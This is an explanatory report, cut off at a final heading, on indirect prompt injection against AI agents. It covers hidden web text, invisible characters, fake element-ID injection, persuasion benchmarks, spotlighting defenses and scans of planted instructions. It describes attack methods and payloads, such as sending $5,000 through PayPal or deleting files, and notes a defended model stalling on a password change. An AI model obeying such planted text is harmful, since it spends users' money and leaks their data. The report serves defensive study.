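# Open Internet Content as a Means of Attacking AI Agents: Text, Images, QR Codes and Code

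## How web content becomes a command to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads content, takes an action such as clicking, sending, buying or running code, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. People use agents to shop, sort mail, book travel and write software, and much of what the agents read comes from the open internet, where anyone can publish. Some people publish planted instructions, which are words placed in a page, picture or file so that an AI reading them will obey them. Security researchers call the attempt to steer an AI this way indirect prompt injection.

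The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing because a third party slips misleading instructions into the material the AI is working from. The user may have made an ordinary request and may never see those instructions.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into clicks and payments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines the harness as the layer connecting a model to its instructions, its tools and the place where its actions run. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

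A web agent repeatedly fetches, reads, decides and acts. The harness fetches a page and adds it to the model's context as plain text, HTML or a screenshot. The context is everything the model can see at that step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps, and whatever the agent has fetched so far. The model uses this context to produce a short text naming the next action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats.

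Every page an agent reads can influence what it does next, and a sentence that enters the context at the third step can still affect the ninth. In a chat window, a bad source produces a bad answer, which a person can read and doubt, but an agent can act on the same source directly, for example by making a payment.

### One sequence, with no reliable mark of who wrote what

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next token from the ones before it. In September 2022, Riley Goodside exposed the problem this causes by asking OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was itself a request to do something else, and GPT-3 followed that request instead of translating it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) pointed out that companies were already building products that joined their own instructions to a stranger's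 text in a single string. Willison named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. Willison hoped for something similar for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database handles commands and data by different routes, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Anything that separates instructions from data therefore has to be added on top of a technology that doesn't distinguish between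 them.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role (developer, user, the model's own output, the output of a tool) and train the model to give each role its proper authority. A web page arrives as tool output, which the model should treat as information and never as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags determine how models represent a text's role. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran the probes on text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. If the tags determined the role, the probes' "user" reading should have been close to zero, but in three of the models it was between 79% and 88%.

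Attacks succeed more often when this misreading is stronger. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause. But in a related attack on six OpenAI models from 2025, Ye and colleagues changed only the style of the attacking text, not its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Models seem to rely on style for much of what the tags were meant to indicate.

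A harmless case from November 2026 shows the same gap in everyday use. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave an algebra quiz to two assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for complete worked answers. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained another problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Their choice is defensible, since a request for complete answers might well cover every question in the file. The person saw a different assignment from the one the software read, and the file gave the software no dependable way to tell which one the person meant.

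Training has helped a good deal. Willison, who named the problem and has followed it since, wrote in June 2026 that the laboratories' efforts had made these attacks much harder to carry out, but that he still would not rely on those efforts where the damage could not be undone. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### From the chat box to the product page

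Goodside typed in his trick himself, while *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of attacks that use text from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues argued that once a system retrieves outside material, an attacker can leave instructions where the system is likely to find them and so affect people he has never dealt with. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. Even text the user could not see on that page influenced the assistant. They also foresaw attacks delivered by email, through code repositories and inside images.

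A user might ask a shopping agent to buy an electric kettle for under £40 and let it use her account with a large online shop, which holds her address and card. The agent searches the shop and reads a listing. The shop wrote the price and the buttons, the seller wrote the description, and strangers wrote the reviews. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests web agents on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because outsiders can fill in so many of their fields.

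One of the reviews contains an instruction that an attacker wrote to look like part of the user's task. The harness copies it into the context along with the price and the description, and the model uses all of this text to choose its next action. The user still gets her kettle if the model ignores the instruction. But if the model treats it as part of the task, it takes an action the attacker chose, perhaps opening a different seller's listing or leaving the shop for another site. The harness performs the click because it is well-formed.

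From there the attack gets easier. The attacker may control the entire next page, and the agent's context now also includes a record of its own decision to go there. At the checkout, the agent uses the user's real login and card. OpenAI and other developers often make agents ask the user before completing a purchase, so she may still stop it if she reads what she is approving. Attackers have already tried to get money this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

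### A confused deputy

The planted review in the kettle story is plain text, not malware. The web has carried hostile code for decades, and browsers are built to contain it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes the two main defenses. A sandbox keeps a page's code away from the user's computer, and the same-origin policy, in use since 1995, keeps one site from reading or changing another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next. The review does not break either defense, and because it runs no program, a scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect it.

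A browser's same-origin policy stops a page's code from reading content that the page embeds from another site, but a browser agent works with the user's access and may be able to read it. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents. Four of the agents (ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet) could read this embedded content. On Atlas, the researchers carried out a complete attack in which one site stole data from another. On the other three, they found the preconditions for such a theft if a prompt injection succeeded, but did not build the attack. Firefox's more cautious design gave the agent only the text of the outer page. When an agent can read embedded content from other sites, the protection the same-origin policy gives the user depends on how well the agent resists planted instructions.

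In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its valid authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let customers name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote over it, destroying the billing records. This happened without a break-in or an error in the code. The compiler held authority from both its owner and its customer, and had no way to specify which it was using.

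Hardy proposed that customers give the compiler a token instead of a file name. The token would both identify a file and grant the right to write to it, so customers could not make the compiler write to files they had no right to change. This solution only partly carries over to agents. A similar scheme can limit which accounts and sites an agent reaches, but within those limits the agent still has to decide what to buy and from whom after reading the attacker's text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion, because they cannot rule it out.

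An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for its renewal. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a new contract. A valid credential shows what an agent can access, but little about how the owner intended it to use that access.

### When harm follows

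An agent that obeys a planted instruction can do only as much damage as its access allows. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (anything that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for), and it can communicate with the outside. Loading an image or offering the user a link can be enough to send information out, so the third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. An ordinary email assistant meets all three, and anyone who knows the address can send it text.

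Willison was concerned with data theft, so his definition misses cases like the kettle, where a planted review can cost the user money without any private information leaving her account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens his list. The second property now includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and the third includes the ability to change something as well as to send something out. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details, so it must ask before making a reservation or paying a deposit.

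If the agent in the kettle example follows Meta's rule by browsing without the user's account, a planted review can probably do no worse than cause a bad recommendation. Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses the most serious consequences but does not prevent misinformation in what the agent reports back.

### Orders and falsehoods

In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published a classification of the whole field. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, sort hostile content into six classes according to the part of the agent's working that it attacks:

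- Content injection traps hide commands in parts of a page or media file that software reads and people do not see.
- Semantic manipulation traps use slanted wording and framing to spoil the agent's reasoning, without openly ordering anything.
- Cognitive state traps corrupt what the agent remembers, looks up or learns from.
- Behavioural control traps are explicit commands to do something unauthorized, such as handing over private data.
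- Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to the same signal, or to one another, so that the harm comes from their combined behaviour.
- Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising it.

The classes overlap, and a hidden order to send money would belong to at least two. Franklin and colleagues say that systemic and human-in-the-loop traps are still largely theoretical.

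A more basic division in the list is between content that gives orders and content that only misinforms. Suppose the review on the kettle's page contains no instruction but falsely states that the kettle failed a safety test. An agent that reads this and buys another brand has used the review just as the user wanted. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would have stopped the planted order but not the false statement, because the statement is data. A careful reader can often detect the order from the text alone, since an order to a buyer's software is out of place in a kettle review, but has to know something about the kettle to recognize that the safety report is false.

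In practice attackers mix orders with lies. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people. In 2025 outside researchers reported one such attack, written as a routine office email, that falsely told ChatGPT it already had permission for what followed. It worked half the time in a test with one particular user request. A filter meant to catch such a message faces, in OpenAI's words, "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", and often lacks the context to judge. A lie can do less than an order because it mostly works through choices the user has already asked the agent to make, but that may be enough for a seller who wants the agent to choose his kettle.

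## Text in web pages: what the agent reads and the visitor does not see

A browser displays a web page for a visitor, but an agent's harness often converts the same page into another form, called the page representation, before the model reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) compares four common representations. The raw response is everything the server sent, including headers, which are lines of technical information sent before the page that browsers do not display. HTML is the page's source code, with its tags, comments and scripts. A snapshot is made after a browser has laid out the page, and lists the page's contents and the parts that respond to a click. Plain text is what remains after a program strips out the tags.

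Many agents read a web page's accessibility tree. Browsers build this outline of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

### One page in four forms

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton published a fake council web page about bin collections and asked his own agents about the bins (Saxton, 2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*). The page gave the collection days and a price of £52 a year. It also carried six planted instructions, each in a different place, including one to email his configuration files to an outside address and one to tell him that the service was free. The table shows what happens to each instruction in the four representations and adds a response header, which he did not use. Saxton tested only the plain-text column. The other columns are based on how servers and browsers normally work.

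| Where the words are | Visitor sees them | Raw response | HTML | Accessibility tree | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response header | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Comment in the source code | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text description of an image | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block styled not to display | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
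| Tiny element that screen readers skip | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A visitor would have seen one of Saxton's six instructions. The page's plain text contained four, mixed in with the collection days. An accessibility tree would normally contain three, because it leaves out blocks styled not to display but keeps text whether or not it stands out from its background. It also includes image descriptions, which blind users need.

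Saxton put his question in three ways, once through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. In all three cases, the system answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. He does not rely on this result, since the next page will use different words. A test of one page on one home system can show which words get through to an agent, but it gives little evidence of how often agents obey them.

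Plain text extracted from a web page keeps hidden words because the page hides them with styling. In the source code, a hidden paragraph may look like any other. Styling rules, often in a separate file, tell the browser to shrink it, push it off the edge of the screen or cover it with something else. The extracting program collects the text between the tags without applying those rules, so it keeps the hidden words. It also discards the tags and styles, and with them the evidence that someone hid the words.

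Checking whether text is visible takes more work. Khodayari and colleagues opened pages in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for scripts to run, located the planted text and checked it for ten kinds of concealment, from low contrast to overlapping layers. An agent that fetches dozens of pages to answer one question has good reason to skip these checks. It also cannot safely discard all hidden text, because legitimate pages hide text too, in menus that open on a click and in labels meant only for screen readers.

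Giving the model HTML preserves many of the clues, and the models in that study followed planted instructions less often when they had those clues. But HTML is long, and some models reached their token limit before they could answer.

PDFs can also contain text that an AI system reads and a person does not see. The hidden text in Howard's algebra quiz included an extra problem and commands addressed to AI systems, such as one to reveal which model was doing the work. Neither assistant visibly obeyed the commands, but the extra problem, which looked like ordinary homework, succeeded.

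### Who can write where

Most hiding places on a page are open only to people who control its code, while visible text is often open to anyone:

- Response headers belong to whoever runs the server. Some site operators have invented header fields addressed to AI systems by name.
- Comments in the source code come from the site's developers and from outside suppliers whose code the page uses.
- Metadata includes the page's title and the short description that appears when someone shares a link. The operator controls these fields but may fill them with a seller's or author's words. Messaging and social platforms copy the description, so a planted instruction can reach an agent that never opened the page.
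- Structured data is a summary for search engines, giving such things as a product's name, price and rating. It too may repeat text from sellers and reviewers.
- Concealed elements require control over the page's layout. The operator has this, and some platforms give sellers or advertisers part of it.
- Visible text includes reviews, comments, posts, profiles, job advertisements and calendar invitations. Often an account is enough to write there, and sometimes an email address.

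A site operator can also show planted text only to agents. The large shop in the kettle example has little reason to do any of this to its own customers' agents. On its pages, the risk comes mainly from sellers and reviewers, who can't hide their text from visitors.

### Text that imitates the agent's own data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that uses visible text and works without giving the agent any instructions. As the paper explains, browser agents use a tool that removes a page's tags and invisible content, then gives the model a list of the remaining buttons, links and passages, each with an identifier, usually a number. The harness keeps a private table that matches each number to the real element, so when the model selects number seven to click, the harness clicks the matching element. The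 numbers are trusted data because the agent's own software assigns them, but the same list also contains untrusted text, such as a stranger's review.

The attacker writes a review containing what looks like another entry in the list. The fake entry describes a harmless button but carries the number of a different, real one. Suppose the user has asked for a summary of the reviews. The model chooses the button that seems to load more of them, and the harness clicks the one that buys the product. This happens because the agent mistakes the attacker's text for its own record of the page. The harness's table is unaltered, and the agent is still working on the user's task.

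Older injection attacks, such as those on databases, need exactly the right punctuation, because the target program splits data into fields by fixed rules. A language model has no such rules, and Choi and colleagues found that imitations often worked even with the wrong punctuation, or after ordinary software had made them harmless by its own standards. The models identified field boundaries largely by how the text looked, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify who wrote a text largely by how it sounds.

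The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission first, but its message did not say which element it was about to click, so the user could not notice the switch. ChatGPT Atlas withstood the attack because it gave elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

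Choi and colleagues then measured the weakness in six models from the second half of 2025. On simulated web pages, the attack success rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. On structured records such as emails and calendar entries, the rate was between 31% and 43% for all six models.

A complete agent running on GPT-5.2 was tested in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Only 0.2% of 935 conventional planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that imitated trusted data.

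Most of the added defenses had the same weakness. A filter that looks for planted instructions flagged about a third of the 935 and none of the 108. Another defense used a second model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, but 45% of the imitations still succeeded because the actions did match. Random labels on the data fields lowered the rate to 29% and left the agent nearly as useful as before. The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total. One system stopped every attack by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting its use, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

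The researchers wrote these attacks themselves and knew the format of the agent's data. It is plausible that a real attacker would know it too, since an outsider can often learn the format by running the same agent on his own computer. Still, the rates reflect attacks by someone well prepared, not what an agent would meet on a typical page.

### Persuasion in plain view

A planted instruction can also appear in visible text written to persuade the agent. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, first published in December 2025, gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, on copies of popular sites. Each planted text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, including authority, scarcity and social proof (suggesting that others have already complied), with one of five techniques known to work on language models. The text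 included a button or a link to another site, and the attack counted as successful if the agent clicked it.

Across six models and 3,780 runs, the agents clicked 25% of the time. GPT-5 had the lowest rate at 13% and DeepSeek-R1 the highest at 43%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was also low, at 17%, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that completes few tasks also falls for fewer attacks. All six models came out between February and August 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, though the comparisons between attacks may be more reliable.

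The choice of persuasion principle mattered somewhat. Social proof accounted for 18% of the successful attacks and unity, an appeal to shared identity, for 10%, where an even split among the seven principles would give each about 14%. The bluntest of the five techniques, telling the agent to ignore its instructions, accounted for 12% of successes, where an even split would give 20%. Every text used some form of persuasion, so the benchmark cannot show how much persuasion added to the success rate of a plain request.

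The form of the bait made a bigger difference. In a controlled test that presented the same 35 texts as buttons and as links in one email task, three models clicked the planted buttons 46% to 66% of the time and the planted links 6% to 9% of the time. Mentioning the user's task also helped the attacker. When the researchers reworded at most a fifth of the text on the calendar site to refer to the event the user had asked about, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs. On the food-delivery site, they rose from 14 to 35. These samples are small. An attacker can often guess the task, because people who open a calendar invitation, for example, usually want to know about the event.

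TRAP also found that it made very little difference whether the agent read a screenshot, the HTML or the accessibility tree. This seems to conflict with the finding by Khodayari and colleagues that representation matters a good deal. The results probably differ because most of the text in their study was hidden, while all of the text in TRAP was visible, so a richer representation had no signs of hiding to preserve.

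### Characters that people cannot see

Some text is invisible even without styling. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. A person can copy a paragraph containing hundreds of them without noticing, but the model receives them with the rest of the text.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models would follow messages written in invisible characters. Each test contained a visible trivia question and a hidden message giving a different answer. Graves counted a model as complying if it gave only the hidden answer. The study collected 8,308 outputs from five models, with and without a tool for running Python code.

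| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Decoding such a message character by character is hard for a language model but trivial for a short program, so an agent that can write and run code can read messages it would otherwise miss.

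These averages exaggerate the danger from a web page, though. In three of the four test conditions, the developer's instructions stated that hidden characters were present, and in two of those they also explained how to decode them. A web page's author cannot add such hints to those instructions. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% when the model had no tools and between 0% and 11% when it did. With both hints and tools, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted ones as a measure of what they do unprompted. The hidden messages were also harmless, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model would carry out a dangerous one.

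A harness can remove these characters before the text reaches the model, which is more dependable than telling the model to ignore them. It has to be selective about which ones it removes, because some Indian scripts and many emoji use invisible characters to join their visible parts.

### Marking what comes from outside

If the model cannot tell where a piece of text came from, the developer can try to make it obvious. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The developer can put special symbols at the beginning and end of the untrusted text, insert a symbol throughout it, or encode it in a form that the model can read but that looks nothing like ordinary prose. In each case, the developer also explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells it not to obey anything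 in the marked text.

These methods worked very well on GPT models from 2023. In a document-summary test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting symbols at either end of the text cut the attack success rate by about half, inserting a symbol throughout the text cut it from around 50% to 3%, and encoding the text cut it to zero. However, the weaker models made mistakes when they decoded the text. The attacks were also easy, all variations on a request to reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on symbols at either end, because an attacker who learned of them could add his own.

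Later tests have been less encouraging. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that spotlighting was only marginally successful on Gemini 2.0, even though the attackers had prepared their texts against the model without it. A plain warning did much better when it came after the untrusted text and just before the model's reply. Across the eight defenses tested, attackers usually did at least as well once they could adapt to the defense.

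*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) tested spotlighting on two current open models. Attacks on Google's Gemma 4 12B succeeded 39.5% of the time without spotlighting and 43.9% with it. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Training the models to resist planted instructions reduced the success rate for both models to 1% or less, although the attackers did not adapt to this defense.

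One reason for the poor results is that an attacker can write labels too. Ye and colleagues put the same command into 212 different wrappings and measured how strongly a model's internal activity classed it as the user's words. Only 24% of the wrappings explicitly claimed that the text came from the user, but these made up the entire top 5%. *PARSE* (2026) describes a related limit of spotlighting, which helps against obvious injections but gives the model no signal when the attacker's text resembles the document around it.

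*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally proves that marking cannot guarantee safety by itself. Suppose a reversible marking *m*, however elaborate, turns a page's text *x* into *m*(*x*), and a model *M* obeys a planted instruction in *x*. Because the marking loses no information, there is a possible model *M*′ that undoes it and then responds as *M* did, so that *M*′(*m*(*x*)) = *M*(*x*). A model that never obeys marked text is safe, but the marking doesn't ensure this behavior, so the developer has to establish it separately.

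Some researchers therefore propose building the label into the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) attaches a record of origin to the model's representation of the text and limits how far material from one source can influence material from another. An attacker who controls only the words of a page cannot change that record. But the application must supply the record correctly, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) predicts that deployments will fail at this step. For example, if someone tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text into the chat box, the system labels it as the user's own.

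A correct label can also be too broad. The kettle's page contains the shop's price and a stranger's review, and a single label for the whole page gives both the same classification. It does not show whether either is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examined an agent memory system that ranks everything from untrusted sources lower. The system failed every question whose evidence came from such a source, so the damage to ordinary work grew in proportion to the share of evidence from those sources.

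An agent also cannot treat every instruction on a page as hostile, because websites often tell visitors what to do, such as entering a code they have just received by email. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained with earlier methods to resist planted instructions sometimes stopped at such steps. In one case, the user had asked the agent to change a password and to finish without further help. The undefended model fetched the verification code and completed the change, while the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

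## What scans of the public web have found

Researchers wrote most of the attacks described so far. Several groups have also searched the live web for instructions that other people planted, to learn how common they are and what their authors want.

Khodayari and colleagues did the most detailed search. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, which they had collected from earlier research and then varied. This sample covered 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named web servers, roughly the same as websites). They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning the internet's numerical addresses and so reach machines that no page links to.

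A matching phrase is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers therefore grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand to see whether each was an instruction to an AI or a discussion of one. They accepted every match in response headers, where such phrases have no ordinary use. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were genuine. These came from 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages and eleven in every million hosts.

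Results from Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Most of those hosts come from searches for planted instructions, so only the Common Crawl figures give an idea of how common such text is.

### A few texts, copied many times

When Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts that differed by only a few words, they got 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request to the AI for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts.

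A third template contains an instruction for the AI to repeat a fixed string endlessly. It appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study, and almost always only once on each. One particular header field was used on 1,017 hosts, which suggests that these are largely the same servers. One operator or one piece of software could be behind all of them, though the study does not establish this. The number of hosts is therefore a poor guide to the number of people involved.

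About 70% of the instances were in parts of a server's response that browsers never display. Including text hidden by styling, about 87% were concealed. Visitors could see only 236 instances.

Site operators had written 78% of the 12,075 instances in Common Crawl themselves. Another 20% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 220 instances were in comments and other posts by users. The review on the kettle's page belongs to this last group, so the archive contains few examples of what might be the most serious attack on a shopper's agent. Planted text was rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, but job and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the ranking.

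Much of the text was old. The researchers found copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps past versions of websites, and 65.8% of those copies already contained planted instructions. This figure exaggerates how long such text lasts, because the sample leaves out every page that had removed its planted text before October 2025. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements had disappeared, often because a listing had closed or a form had changed.

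### Attacks, defenses and jokes

The researchers also labeled each instance by its apparent aim. The counts in the table add up to more than 15,387 because one text can have several aims.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | What the text tries to make an AI do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce junk or, less often, run destructive commands |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Leave personal details or copyrighted work alone |
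| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Reveal that it is an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop its task for another, with no evident purpose |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Promote a product, cite a source or write a good review |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Disclose its instructions or other secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the counts in the table imply that at least 1,617 of the study's 2,042 hosts carried both. A site owner who fills the output of a scraper (a program that copies content from websites in bulk) with random numbers may be trying to protect the personal details on his pages. Scrapers and crawlers were the main targets in the whole collection.

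Agents built on language models do not consistently respect robots.txt, the file site owners usually use to tell automated visitors what they may fetch. Some owners therefore address the model directly and forbid it to reuse a biography or train on an article. Texts meant to protect personal details were spread thinly over 1,501 hosts, while those asserting copyright were concentrated on 357, a pattern that would fit larger publishers.

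Other site owners only want to know whether a visitor is a machine. They usually put text in a form or forum that asks any AI reading it to include a certain word in its answer. Employers use this method to spot applicants who let an agent fill in the application. Fewer texts ask the AI to contact a particular address, which a person would have no reason to do.

Job applicants also target employers this way, but the study found only 48 texts meant to make a screening system favor a candidate. Texts about reputation are mostly meant to promote products or force citations. The study found 13 attempts at data theft, less than one in a thousand, and nine of those targeted only the model's own instructions.

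Defensive text meant only to stop scrapers can still harm people who use agents. Someone who asks for a summary of a public page may get random numbers or a refusal instead. Other defenses harm the user more. Google, which ran its own scan, describes a site that sends AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

Some web pages contain instructions to AI systems that are meant to help. Google also found sites whose owners ask AI systems to add relevant context when they summarize a page. Security researchers who study hostile pages use such instructions too. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the malicious examples it reproduces.

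### How often models comply

To test whether the planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly sampled 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. The models included open ones from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families and closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT. Each model received each page in all four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every output.

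The models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. The 0.2% figure overstates the models' resistance, because 25.8% of the runs on raw responses ended in an error. Small models did worst, complying 8% of the time on plain text. The closed models complied in 5 of 800 runs. In six cases a model warned about the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

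This test measured only summarizing. A full agent works through many steps and has safeguards that the test left out, so it could comply more or less often. The sample also counted each distinct text once, whether it appeared on one page or on thousands. The 1.6% is therefore not the probability that an agent will obey a planted instruction it encounters on the web.

### What security companies have reported

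Google's search, published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl and began with known prompt injection phrases. Gemini then judged whether the suspicious text fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed what was left. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection. The genuine injections included many pranks, such as a hidden request that assistants change their tone, as well as attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away.

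Google also found a small number of malicious texts written to obtain private data or delete files on a user's machine. It judged them unsophisticated. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google did not see large-scale use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google reported that the number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Journalists and researchers have often quoted this figure, but it is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the underlying counts. The increase could be a dozen pages or several thousand. The archive's monthly editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for that. An increase is plausible because agents have become more useful targets.

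Unit 42 used its company's own monitoring data. Its main example, reported in December 2025, is a clearly criminal attack on a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI reviewing the advertisement that the seller's claims had already passed a compliance check. The target was probably an automated system that decides which advertisements a platform carries, because one approval could put the scam in front of many people.

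Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using planted instructions, but it knows of no confirmed case in which a text like this one deceived a working ad checker. It also grades attacks by the harm they would do if they succeeded, so a request to destroy data counts as critical even if no agent could carry it out.

The security company Forcepoint published ten examples in the same month as Google. Their aims, as Sewani describes them in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, include stealing a secret key, deleting files, sending $5,000 through PayPal, collecting donations, opening an administrator's page, diverting visitors and making an AI refuse to answer. He concludes that criminals are already using the technique across the open web, and that similar texts on different sites suggest organized tools.

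Several of the ten look more like the work of site owners amusing themselves or protesting. One hidden text claims that the copyright owner forbids an answer and proposes a poem about corn instead. Another credits the blog's own author and asks the AI to repeat the word "cows". A third is in a code comment labeled as AI humor, though Sewani reads the label as a disguise. The text that asks for a secret key also tells the AI not to give away "the flag", the term in hacking contests for the hidden answer that players look for. Its author may have wanted to stop players from using an AI to solve the puzzle. People copy jokes from one another, just as criminals share tools, so a shared template doesn't show who wrote a text.

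The request for $5,000 is harder to classify. Sewani takes the exact sum and step-by-step directions as signs of a serious attack. That may be right, but a joke could contain the same details. In either case, an agent with access to a PayPal account would lose the money if it followed the directions.

### Two campaigns that asked for money

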